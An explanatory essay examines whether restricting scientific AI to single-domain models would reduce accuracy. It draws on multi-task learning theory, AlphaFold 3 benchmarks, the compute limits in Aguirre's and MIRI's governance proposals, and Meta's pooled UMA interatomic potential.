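# Does keeping scientific AI narrow cost accuracy? The evidence from models trained across several domains

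## The argument that narrow models give up accuracy

Scientists use machine learning to predict things that are slow or expensive to measure, such as the shape of a protein, the energy of a crystal or next week's weather. Most of the early models were narrow. A team gathered data on one problem and trained a model that could do nothing else. More recently, developers have trained single models on data from several sciences and adapted large general-purpose models to scientific work.

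Some proposals for making AI safer would limit AI for science to models built for one domain or application. We call a rule or agreement of this sort a *narrow-science policy*. Supporters hope that a model that can only predict protein shapes is easier to control than one with broad abilities, and that people would still get most of the medicines and materials they want from AI.

One objection is that such a policy would make the science worse. It has three steps:

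1. A *pooled model* (one model trained on data from several domains together) makes smaller errors than a *specialist* (a model trained for one domain or task only).
2. A narrow-science policy forbids pooled models.
3. So a narrow-science policy costs science the difference between the two errors.

If this argument is right, supporters of the policy have to show that the extra safety is worth the less accurate predictions. But each step needs checking. Step 1 is a claim about experiments that may hold in one science but not another. Step 2 depends on the wording of the rule. Step 3 subtracts one error from another, which works only if the errors come from the right two models, and a published comparison doesn't guarantee that.

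### Why training on several domains might help

There is a respectable theory behind step 1. Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations (COLT 1995)*, split a model into two parts. One part, the representation, turns raw input into useful features. The other is an output function that turns those features into an answer for one particular task. If *n* tasks share a single representation, Baxter proved, the number of examples *m* that is enough for each task to generalise well obeys

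m = O(a + b/n),

where *a* grows with the variety of output functions the learner has to choose among and *b* with the variety of representations. (The O means "at most a fixed multiple of", for a given level of accuracy.) A learner that takes each task alone gets only m = O(a + b). Finding a good representation is the expensive part when *b* is much larger than *a*, which Baxter argued is the case in speech and character recognition, and pooling spreads that expense over all the tasks.

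Baxter's other result matters more for policy. Once a learner has found a representation from enough tasks, it needs only O(a) examples to learn a new task from the same family. *Shared pretraining* follows the same logic. A model is first trained on broad data, then adapted to a particular task by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on that task's data. The finished model can be narrow even though its pretraining was broad.

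The saving exists only if the tasks share a representation, since otherwise there is nothing to divide by *n*. These results are also only upper bounds on the number of examples needed. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) points out that a rigorous proof that learning many tasks beats learning one would also need a matching lower bound.

*An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) gives a less formal account, listing five mechanisms by which learning several tasks together can help a network. One is that every dataset has its own noise, so a model that must fit two datasets is less likely to mistake the noise in either for a pattern. Another is that a useful feature may be hard to learn from task A but easy to learn from task B, so a model trained on both learns it from B and uses it for A. The effect of learning other domains is called *positive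 transfer* when it lowers the error on one domain and *negative transfer* when it raises that error.

### A gap between two models is not the cost of a rule

Now take some invented numbers. Four models predict the same quantity, and lower error is better:

| Model (all figures invented) | Error |
|---|---|
| The published specialist | 20 |
| The same specialist, retrained with the pooled model's computing budget | 17 |
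| The pooled model | 16 |
| A narrow model, fine-tuned from a broad base | 15 |

In the paper that introduces the pooled model, the published specialist has an error of 20 and the pooled model has an error of 16. The *raw gap* is the specialist's error minus the pooled model's, here 4, whatever the cause. For example, the specialist might have a higher error because it is three years old and its developers had a tenth of the hardware.

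Finding out requires a *matched comparison*, in which the specialist and pooled models have the same architecture, size, in-domain data and computing budget. (Researchers measure that budget in *FLOP*, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run.) Suppose that the two models here differed only in computing budget, and that retraining the specialist on the larger budget brings it down to 17. The gap shrinks to 1. This remainder is the *transfer gain*, the only part of the original 4 that came from learning several domains together. The other 3 came from using more computing in training, which a narrow-science policy needn't forbid.

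Even the transfer gain isn't what the policy costs. The *policy cost* is

error of the best model the rule permits − error of the best model anyone could build without the rule.

In the example, the most accurate of the four models is the narrow one fine-tuned from a broad base, with an error of 15. If the rule applies only to the finished model and allows fine-tuning from such a base, this model is permitted and the policy cost is 0. If the rule forbids all pooled training, including the training of the base, the best permitted model is the retrained specialist, with an error of 17, and the policy cost is 2. The policy cost therefore depends on whether the rule covers pretraining, and neither figure matches the raw gap or the transfer gain.

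The extra error of 2 may not matter in practice. Many uses have a *practical target*, the largest error that is good enough for the job. If the target here is 18, the retrained specialist meets it, and the strict rule makes no difference in use. The published figures would have misled us because they put the specialist's error at 20, which misses the target, and the pooled model's at 16, which meets it. The rule would then seem to take a working tool away from its users.

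Not all the errors in this reasoning favour the policy, though. Nobody knows the error of the best possible model, only that of the best one built so far. If an unrestricted developer later reached an error of 10, the strict rule would add 7 to the error, well above the raw gap of 4. Some work also has no natural threshold. For example, a chemist who ranks a million candidate molecules but can test only the top fifty gains a little from every reduction in error.

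### The case that specialists win anyway

The strongest general argument against this objection would defeat it at step 1. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in deep learning, argue that specialisation beats generality as a matter of principle. They are criticising the field's ambition to build artificial general intelligence, not discussing regulation. But if they're right, pooled models should perform worse than well-made specialists, and a narrow-science policy would give up no accuracy.

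They start from biology and economics, where organisms and firms that fit one niche closely tend to push out those that fit many loosely. For machine learning, they rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, negative transfer, the finite capacity of any model, and the success of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

A small example shows how the no-free-lunch theorem works. Suppose three objects each carry a label of 0 or 1, and a learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third. The eight possible labellings form pairs that agree on the first two labels and differ on the third. Any guess is right for one member of a pair and wrong for the other, so every method of guessing scores exactly 50% when averaged over all eight labellings. Likewise, in the general theorem, for each problem on which a method does well there is what *Statistical Learning Theory*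 (2008) calls an "inverse" problem on which it does badly.

All of this depends on giving equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all of those problems are pure noise that no scientist works on. David Wolpert, who proved the early versions of the theorem, writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the theorems should "in no sense" count as advocating a uniform distribution over problems, which he treats as a tool for proving other results. How well an algorithm does in practice depends on how well it is aligned with the problems people bring to it.

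Whether one approach can suit different sciences depends on how alike their problems are. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used compression to look for common structure. Random data can't be compressed much, so if a trained network lets you store a dataset's labels in far less space than listing them would take, the labels aren't random. They found such savings on most of the datasets they tried. They also reshaped tables of airline delays and clicks on web links into images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. They could still prove limits on these networks' error, even though the tables have no spatial structure. They conclude that real datasets tend toward simple patterns, and that neural networks do too.

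This is good evidence that the theorem does not require a separate tool for every problem, but it is not evidence for pooling.

 

Goldblum and colleagues show that one kind of architecture suits many problems, but they didn't train a single set of weights on several sciences and compare it with specialists. Wolpert warns that showing real problems are non-uniform does not by itself establish which algorithm to use on them. The no-free-lunch theorem also compares learning algorithms, whereas a specialist and a pooled model can run the same algorithm on different data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect either to be more accurate in chemistry.

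Negative transfer is a better argument, because it does happen. Goldfeder and colleagues describe tasks that compete for capacity in a network or pull its parameters in opposite directions. But they also grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Ruder, whom they cite on the point, describes negative transfer as the harm that can come from sharing information with an *unrelated* task. Developers can also design against it. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes architectures that give each task some private features, so that tasks share information only where it helps. How much two given sciences have in common remains an empirical question.

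The capacity argument has a similar gap. Goldfeder and his co-authors reason that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. That counts against a machine that can do anything, but a pooled scientific model covers only a handful of domains, and its developers can make it larger. It is fair to worry that a model of fixed size will have less capacity for each domain, which is one reason matched comparisons hold size constant.

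Their best-known line is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. They expect that a system asked to do both won't match a specialist at proteins unless it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by routing each query to a dedicated part of the network. The example favours their side, since proteins and laundry have almost nothing in common, while proteins, RNA and drug molecules are all made of atoms that obey the same physical laws. The exception for routing is also a large concession, because a network with dedicated parts is still one model trained on many domains, which a strict narrow-science policy would forbid. Their preferred route to fast specialisation begins with learning generic knowledge from unlabelled data, which is close to shared pretraining. Their paper therefore supports narrow skills in the finished system much better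 than it supports narrow training.

### What AlphaFold does and doesn't show

AlphaFold 2 is a fair example of a narrow model. Every two years the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, ask research groups to predict molecular structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins in the 2020 round. The median score of the best predictions passed 90 out of 100 on GDT_TS, a measure of how closely the predicted backbone follows the real one.

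AlphaFold's developers then made it broader. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a single model that predicts the joint structure of proteins, nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), ions and small molecules such as drugs. The paper reports that the model beat strong specialist methods in all but one category. On 428 complexes of a protein with a small molecule, it placed the molecule more accurately than Vina, a standard docking program, even though only Vina received information from the solved structure. It also beat the previous AlphaFold on single proteins and on complexes of several proteins, with a marked improvement for antibodies.

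These results appear to confirm step 1 of the objection on the other side's favourite example. But the gaps aren't adjusted for other changes between the two versions. The developers replaced the network's main processing block, reduced its use of evolutionary data, changed the training procedure, and swapped the part that produces the final structure for a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. The paper's main text and methods describe no version of AlphaFold 3 trained on proteins alone, the specialist needed for a matched comparison. So we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement, if any, came from the wider range of molecules. A better architecture could even have hidden some negative transfer.

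Training on pooled data may have a drawback. Some of the model's abilities peaked early and then declined, most likely because it was overfitting to small datasets, while others still needed more training. The developers adjusted how often each dataset was sampled and chose the final model by a weighted average of its scores. Developers of a specialist model could stop training when it performed best on its one task. Abramson and his co-authors also mention a case in which a broader model seems to have done worse. RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a generalist from another group, scored slightly below the more specialised RoseTTAFold2NA on nucleic acid benchmarks.

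Independent tests make the gain on proteins look small. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) compares the public AlphaFold 3 server, which Elofsson entered in the 2024 round, with systems built on AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 averaged 87.1 against about 85.5 on GDT_TS for individual protein domains, and 0.53 against 0.46 for complexes on DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted parts fit together. The lead on complexes disappeared when another group ran AlphaFold 2 many more times per target, so a permitted specialist could have closed that gap with more computing alone. Elofsson leaves open whether more runs would have improved AlphaFold 3 too. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering*, by another team, reports running both versions on 12 single-chain proteins, with average scores of 0.825 and 0.838 on a scale from 0 to 1.

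There wasn't much room for a larger gain. Kryshtafovych and his co-authors judge that predictions for most single proteins already agree with experiment about as well as experimental uncertainty allows. The AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 servers had the same median score in 2024, and AlphaFold 2 had a lower average because it did badly on a minority of targets. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* singles out another advantage of AlphaFold 3, which was better at identifying which of its own predictions were reliable. This helps a biologist who has to pick one structure to work with.

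The broader model has most to offer on small molecules, which a protein-only model cannot handle at all. In the 2024 round, AlphaFold 3 comfortably outperformed every participating group on sets of drug-like compounds from pharmaceutical companies, although predictions in this category often fell short of experimental accuracy. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) also describes its potential as strong, with caveats.

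AlphaFold 3's results on RNA are disappointing. In 2024 it scored 0.46 out of 1 on single RNA strands, while Vfold, which combines deep learning with a traditional method, scored 0.51. The CASP organisers think deep learning is weak here most likely because so few RNA structures exist to learn from. Baxter's theory predicts that pooling helps most when data is scarce, so one might have hoped for a better score if knowledge of proteins carried over well to RNA. In *Limits of deep-learning-based RNA prediction methods*, Ludaic and Elofsson (2026) tested ten deep learning methods and found that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1, another model that handles several kinds of molecule, did best on single RNAs. Both were reliable mainly on shapes that resemble their training data. These results are only weak evidence against strong transfer from proteins to RNA, because an RNA-only version of AlphaFold 3 might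 have done worse still.

### Four questions for any claimed gain

AlphaFold 3 illustrates how much a headline result can leave unanswered. Even when a pooled model is more accurate, we have to answer four questions about the science concerned to estimate how much accuracy we would lose by keeping models narrow.

1. **Was the comparison matched?** If the two models differ in architecture, size, computing budget or in-domain data, the result is a raw gap and may contain no transfer at all.
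2. **Where did the gain come from?** More computing, a better design and more data from the same domain are all open to a specialist. Only positive transfer requires other domains.
3. **Could a permitted model keep it?** This depends on whether the rule allows fine-tuning from a broad base, and also on where it draws the borders of a domain. A regulator who treats "the structure of biological molecules" as one domain would let AlphaFold 3 through as a specialist. One who treats proteins, RNA and drugs as three domains would ban it.
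4. **Did it cross a practical target?** Abramson and his co-authors count a small molecule as correctly placed if it lies within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position, on average over its atoms. An improvement from 1.5 to 1.2 leaves that verdict unchanged, and an improvement from 2.5 to 1.8 turns a failure into a success.

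## What two proposals for narrow AI would permit

Step 2 of the objection is that a narrow-science policy forbids pooled models. Two proposals are worded in enough detail to check this. One is a long essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and the other is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Both are mainly about getting governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. They are relevant to science because Aguirre and MIRI both promise that useful, narrow AI could continue.

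Neither proposal forbids a model merely for learning from several sciences. Both rely heavily on limits on computing, which affect a different set of models than a limit on the number of domains would.

### The combination Aguirre objects to

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects to systems that combine high autonomy (acting without human direction), high generality (handling a wide range of tasks and adapting to new ones) and high intelligence (being good at cognitive tasks). He does not object to powerful AI as such. He takes the letters A-G-I to stand for these three properties, and he wants governments to keep systems that combine them off the market until developers can guarantee control. He calls the alternative "Tool AI", which is broader than narrow AI because it also includes fairly general systems that stay under human control.

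An appendix turns the three properties into rough tests:

- A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much oversight, as a self-driving car does.
- It is strongly general if it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, qualifies.
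- It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

Aguirre lists AlphaFold as intelligent but not general. Under his scheme, its developers would need no permission to train it, though regulators might ask for a safety case (a documented argument that the risks are acceptable) before release, depending on its use. A model strong in two of the three properties would need registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits. A model strong in all three would need official approval of a safety plan before training.

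None of these tests depends on how many scientific domains a model covers. UMA, Meta's model of atoms, predicts energies and forces for molecules, materials and catalysts. Although it is a pooled model, Meta deliberately trained it for each of these areas, so it probably isn't "general" in Aguirre's sense. A regulator could disagree, since "wide scope" is vague, but UMA would then move up a tier and face registration and audits rather than a ban.

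Whether a system is narrow does matter legally elsewhere in the proposal. Aguirre wants developers of systems high in all three properties to be strictly liable, which means they pay for harm even if they weren't at fault. They can avoid strict liability by showing that a system is small, weak, passive, narrow or guaranteed to be controllable. He defines a narrow system as one with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" that it was specifically designed and trained for. UMA fits this definition fairly well, because it does the same task for every collection of atoms.

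The definition is harder to apply to TxGemma, Google's family of models for drug discovery tasks, because Google fine-tuned it from Gemma 2, a general language model, and it may retain some of that model's wider abilities. But narrowness is only one of several grounds for exemption, and TxGemma could probably qualify as small instead. Aguirre would set the limit for "small" at no more than a tenth of his cap on training compute, which means 10^26 FLOP or less, and TxGemma is some way below that.

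Aguirre makes one exception, suggesting that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. The risk comes from the subject matter, so splitting a broad model into specialists wouldn't remove it.

### What he expects science to lose

Aguirre thinks we "may lose surprisingly little" by giving up AGI and superintelligence. He argues that many of the most capable systems, including those for scientific prediction, are already narrow, and that human scientists can supply the general understanding. He says we don't need an AI nuclear physicist to do better nuclear physics, because we already have human ones. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, and considers this a real drawback.

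I find this plausible for tools like AlphaFold, but Aguirre is comparing scientists who use tools with autonomous artificial scientists. He gives no data on whether a tool trained on one science predicts as well as a tool trained on five, and his proposal doesn't depend on the answer.

Aguirre assumes in a footnote that broad training helps. He expects developers with a fixed computing budget to use perhaps half of it on general pretraining and the other half on training for a narrower range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman at those tasks, with near-human general intelligence as a backup. He presents this shared pretraining followed by specialisation as a natural way to work within his limits.

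### How his computing limits work

The compute limits are a backstop in case the tests for autonomy, generality and intelligence fail. Developers would have to report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. Governments would prohibit anything above 10^27 FLOP in total or 10^20 FLOP per second. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with roughly a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running a model, so the upper speed limit corresponds to about a hundred thousand.

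By his figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a fiftieth of the cap, and no model had reached the cap when he wrote in March 2025. He envisions an international agency that could lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers found ways to prove their systems safe.

A fine-tuned model's computing total includes all the computing that went into its base model, and a distilled model's total (distilled models are small ones trained on the outputs of a larger one) includes the larger model's. A developer therefore can't train an enormous general model, fine-tune it on chemistry and report only the computing used for fine-tuning.

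Aguirre also counts computing used to prepare the data toward his cap of 10^27 FLOP. Read literally, that might include the quantum-mechanical simulations that produce training data for models like UMA, even though the rule is aimed at superintelligence. This would rarely matter under his cap. Training UMA took an estimated 10^22 FLOP or so, a hundred-thousandth of the limit.

### A much lower ceiling

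The treaty is far stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run the system. It would sort new training runs by size:

| Computing used in the run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
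| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited unless exempted |

A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model after pretraining. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.

A run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week on 16 H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Reaching 10^24 FLOP on the same chips would take two years. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. So a well-funded university group could train small scientific models on any mixture of sciences without asking anyone's permission.

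Developers face a heavy burden for training runs between the two thresholds. They must give officials an estimate of the total computing and access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it sees worrying abilities. A hospital group with patient records, or a drug company with unpublished compounds, might well decide this is too much trouble, even though the draft includes protections against copying and disclosure.

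Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computing used in training instead. They set the ceiling a little below the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. That reasoning is about language models, but the same ceiling applies to a model that has learned about weather.

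The draft presumes that any unauthorised training that breaks its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. This clause would cover a laboratory that trained a chemistry model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without an exemption, however narrow the model was.

### Could a scientific model get an exemption?

The draft would allow carve-outs for narrow AI without guaranteeing them. Its main text says that the coalition "makes explicit carve-outs" for safe, application-specific AI. But Paragraph 4 of Article IV, which would have legal force, says only that the technical body *may* authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. The United States or China could veto any carve-out.

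A carve-out could allow a run above 10^24 FLOP with oversight, and could create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Drug discovery could plausibly count as medical technology. Materials science and weather forecasting are not on the list, so their developers would have to persuade the Director-General that the work was safe. MIRI describes the carve-outs more narrowly, as covering specialised runs such as those for "narrow safety or medical purposes".

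The draft does not define "narrow" or "application-specific", so an official would have to decide, without a test, whether a model for all of chemistry counts as one application or many. This is the domain-border problem again, but here it arises only for models large enough to need an exemption or special treatment.

Article VIII permits and encourages application-specific research that doesn't advance general cognitive abilities, and it names drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. But it applies to research and doesn't lift the ceiling on training in Article IV, so a scientist could be free to study drug discovery with AI and still be forbidden to train the model she wanted.

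The research rules may also reduce the accuracy of scientific models. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list, and according to the draft's notes, the research ban would need to cover all work that might make AI more efficient to train. A team planning a redesign like AlphaFold 3's in a large run would have to wait for the technical body to approve the methods. If the body refused, or took two years, specialists would lose as much accuracy as pooled models, so a comparison between the two wouldn't detect the loss.

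Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that their proposal "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". They also list expense to industry, some risk of authoritarian abuse and the loss of the American lead in AI. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. They hope the research restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but they don't estimate how much accuracy any science would lose.

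### Counting domains and counting FLOP

The objection seems to be about a third rule that neither proposal contains, under which every finished scientific model must serve one domain or application. To compare this rule with the two proposals, we need rough training budgets for a few models.

TxGemma's has to include its base. A standard estimate for training a language model of this kind is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

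where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are the word fragments it reads. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. The largest TxGemma starts from Gemma 2 27B, which has about 27 billion parameters and which Google trained on about 13 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (27 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

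Aguirre says AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, which is about 2 × 10^20 operations. He doesn't say which version he means, and the ratio is clearly a round number, but AlphaFold would reach the treaty's first threshold only if his figure were fifty times too low.

| Model | Training FLOP (approximate) | One domain per finished model | Draft treaty, if trained from scratch today | Aguirre's computing limits |
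|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 2 × 10^20 | Allowed | Allowed without approval | No report |
| UMA | 10^22 | Forbidden, if branches of chemistry are separate domains | On the line where approval begins | No report |
| TxGemma 27B, with its base | 2 × 10^24 | Allowed | Base forbidden without an exemption | No report |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Forbidden | Forbidden | No report |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Report required |

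The rules give the same result for AlphaFold but different results for UMA and TxGemma. UMA was trained on several kinds of chemistry, so a strict rule on domains would forbid it, but the treaty would at most require approval because the model is small. TxGemma serves one application, so a rule on finished models would allow it, but training its base model again would take twice the compute the treaty allows. Aguirre's limits would permit all five models.

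The estimate for UMA, "about 10^22" operations, is too close to the threshold to show whether the model would need approval. The counting rules might decide it. Scher and his co-authors count either half-precision operations, which are less precise and take less computing power, or the operations actually performed, whichever total is higher. Models of atoms often need more precise arithmetic than language models do, and each of those operations could count as more than one half-precision operation. Even if UMA needed approval, its training compute could grow up to a hundredfold before reaching the ceiling.

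So step 2 of the objection fails for both proposals as written. If training on several branches of chemistry makes a model like UMA more accurate, developers could keep that gain under either proposal. The treaty has more effect where the accuracy comes from a very large general model. It could also hold back a specialized model, if the best model of proteins alone someday needed 10^25 FLOP. That would be a real drawback of the treaty, but it would have nothing to do with transfer between domains.

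A developer whose base model was too large could still use a smaller one. With the same 13 trillion tokens, the formula allows about 13 billion parameters, roughly half as many as Gemma 2 27B has, before training reaches 10^24 FLOP. How much the policy set back drug discovery would then depend on how much accuracy was lost by using the smaller base model, and comparing TxGemma with a specialist doesn't measure that.

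### Existing models would remain available

The draft treaty restricts new training but lets people keep using existing models, including ones far above the ceiling. Developers therefore wouldn't have to start again from nothing, as the treaty column in the table assumes they would. Scher and his co-authors count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have openly released the weights (the learned parameters needed to run a model) of many of them, and the draft treats those releases as irreversible.

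Scientists could therefore keep using TxGemma, and could also build something similar from the existing Gemma 2 27B. By the same formula, fine-tuning a model of that size would need approval above about 62 billion tokens and would be forbidden above roughly 620 billion, which is about a twentieth of the text Google used to train the base model. The upper limit is ample for many specialised uses, though a team retraining the model heavily on new scientific data might exceed it.

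The treaty is less strict on this point than Aguirre's proposal. His top risk tier prohibits training or using a model above 10^27 FLOP, with no exception for models already built. A scientific tool fine-tuned from such a model would also be prohibited, because he counts the base model's compute toward the tool's total.

The accuracy lost under the treaty would also change with time. On the day it took effect, researchers would have the same general models as the day before, so the loss from the ceiling would be close to zero. Five years later, they might still be adapting those models, while an unrestricted developer would have moved on to better ones. Specialist models trained below 10^24 FLOP could keep improving with new data. The later gap depends on how quickly general models would have improved, so comparing today's specialist with a model built on today's best language model is of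 little use for estimating it.

The draft's permission to use old models is also conditional. It rests on the judgment that the AI of August 2025 wasn't obviously capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence just by being used. If developers built a more dangerous model before governments signed, the rules would have to control its use as well as its training, according to the draft. The longer governments waited, the better the existing models would be for science, and the weaker the case for leaving their use unrestricted.

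## One model for molecules, materials and catalysts

The answers to many questions in chemistry depend on energy. A crystal tends to be stable if no competing arrangement of its atoms has a lower energy, and a good catalyst holds a molecule neither too tightly nor too loosely. The standard way to calculate these energies is density functional theory (DFT), which works them out from the behaviour of the electrons. A single structure can take hours, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms makes the calculation take eight times as long.

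An *interatomic potential* is a much faster substitute. It takes the element and position of every atom and returns the total energy. The slope of that energy as an atom moves gives the force on the atom. A simulation uses the forces to move every atom a tiny step, calculates new forces and repeats, sometimes millions of times. Developers train machine-learned potentials on structures with energies and forces already calculated with DFT. The trained model needs less than a second per structure.

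A potential is meant to imitate DFT, so its error is the average difference between its results and DFT's, usually given in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). Breaking a typical chemical bond takes several thousand meV.

### Why each branch of chemistry had its own model

DFT comes in many versions. Nobody can calculate exactly how electrons affect one another, so chemists choose an approximation, called a functional, that suits their problem. Materials scientists mostly use one called PBE, while the largest dataset of molecules uses a more computationally demanding one, ωB97M-V. The two give different energies for the same atoms, so training a model on both without labelling which is which gives it conflicting targets.

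Mixing training data calculated in different ways can greatly reduce accuracy, even within a single science. In *Assessing the Transferability of General-Purpose Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Heterogeneous Catalysis*, Peuch, Whiteside and colleagues (2026) tested 18 potentials on catalysis problems. Most did much worse when molecules containing oxygen approached surfaces containing tungsten, nickel, cobalt or molybdenum. Peuch and colleagues trace the problem to training data that mix plain PBE with a corrected version, which a major materials database applies to these metals when oxygen is present. The one model that didn't have this problem was fine-tuned only on plain PBE data. Apparent negative transfer between sciences may therefore result from combining labels calculated in two different ways.

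The other obstacle was the computing time needed to produce training data. Each example requires a DFT calculation, so most groups could build only a small dataset for the problem they were studying.

### How UMA learns from five datasets

UMA, which Meta released in May 2025, is the largest attempt so far to get past both obstacles. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, pooled five datasets with 459 million structures between them:

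| Dataset | What it covers | Structures (millions) | Average atoms per structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMat24 | Inorganic materials | 101 | 19 |
| OMol25 | Molecules | 76 | 52 |
| OC20, extended | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 229 | 77 |
| OMC25 | Crystals made of organic molecules | 25 | 130 |
| ODAC25 | Gases in metal-organic frameworks | 29 | 178 |

(Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals that might capture carbon dioxide from the air.)

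The developers dealt with the clash between versions of DFT by giving the model an extra input that names one of the five datasets. The user picks the dataset whose version of DFT the model should imitate, so the same atoms can have different energies under the materials and molecules settings.

A model of so many kinds of chemistry needs a lot of parameters, but a large network is too slow to run millions of times. The small and medium versions of UMA get around this with a *mixture of linear experts*. In an ordinary network, a layer multiplies its input *x* by one table of weights. Here each layer has several tables, *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on, called experts, and blends their outputs:

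y = Σ α_k W_k x,

where the α_k are shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A small part of the network sets the shares from the elements present, the electric charge, the spin of the electrons and the dataset input.

Because each expert only multiplies its input by a table of weights, the model can blend the tables first and multiply once. Suppose two experts have a single weight each, 2 and 6, and shares of 0.75 and 0.25. For an input of 10, running the experts separately gives 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30. Merging the weights first gives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3, and 3 × 10 is also 30. The developers made the shares independent of the atoms' positions, so the shares normally stay fixed during a simulation. The software therefore merges the experts once at the start and then runs an ordinary network at every step. The medium model, UMA-M, has 1.4 billion parameters but uses about 50 million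 for each structure.

It is unclear how much the domains share within this design. Wood and his colleagues found that catalysis and materials used many of the same experts, but the experts for molecules hardly overlapped with the rest, apart from a few also used for molecular crystals. In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026) studied the numbers that such models compute internally to describe each atom, testing how well a linear formula could convert a model's description under one dataset into its description under another. UMA's descriptions differed far more between datasets than those of the other designs they tested, including separate models trained on one dataset each. This is close to the prediction by Goldfeder and his co-authors that a broad system would have to recover specialisation internally.

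*Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), which introduces a pooled model called SevenNet-Omni, divides the network differently, into parameters shared by all datasets and smaller sets that each serve one dataset. The paper explains that if the dataset-specific parameters fit their own data too closely, they compensate for errors in the shared parameters on that data, and the errors reappear on unfamiliar structures.

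### Specialists and pooled models of the same size

Wood and his colleagues trained specialist models to compare with their pooled model, which the AlphaFold 3 team did not do. The results depend heavily on model size.

At the small size, with about 6 million parameters in use, pooled models without experts were always worse than specialists. This negative transfer fits the worry that a network of fixed capacity has less capacity for each domain when it covers several. With experts, the small pooled model, UMA-S, was about as good as the specialists.

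On molecules, though, the specialist model trained only on molecular data was still slightly more accurate. It had lower energy errors than UMA-S on six of ten test sets and lower force errors on seven. In most cases where UMA-S had the lower energy error, the difference was less than 2%.

Experts can also improve models trained on a single domain, so their benefit isn't an advantage of pooling. In a separate experiment, the team added eight experts to two small models trained only on molecules, and errors fell by about 10% on average. The specialists in the main small-scale comparison had no experts. With them, they would probably have beaten the pooled model, at least on molecules.

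Molecular crystals are the exception. UMA-S had an error of 0.91 meV per atom, against 1.05 for a small model trained on molecular crystals alone, and the difference was much bigger on a harder test. Organic molecules, including many drugs, can pack into several different crystals, and chemists want to know which packing is most stable. On structures from an international blind test, UMA-S's error in the energy that holds the crystal together was 2.7 kilojoules per mole, against 6.2 for the specialist. Wood and his co-authors treat an error of up to 3 as good enough to replace DFT in many tasks of this kind, so the pooled model passed and the specialist failed. (Two later versions of UMA score 3.0 and 3.2, about on the line.)

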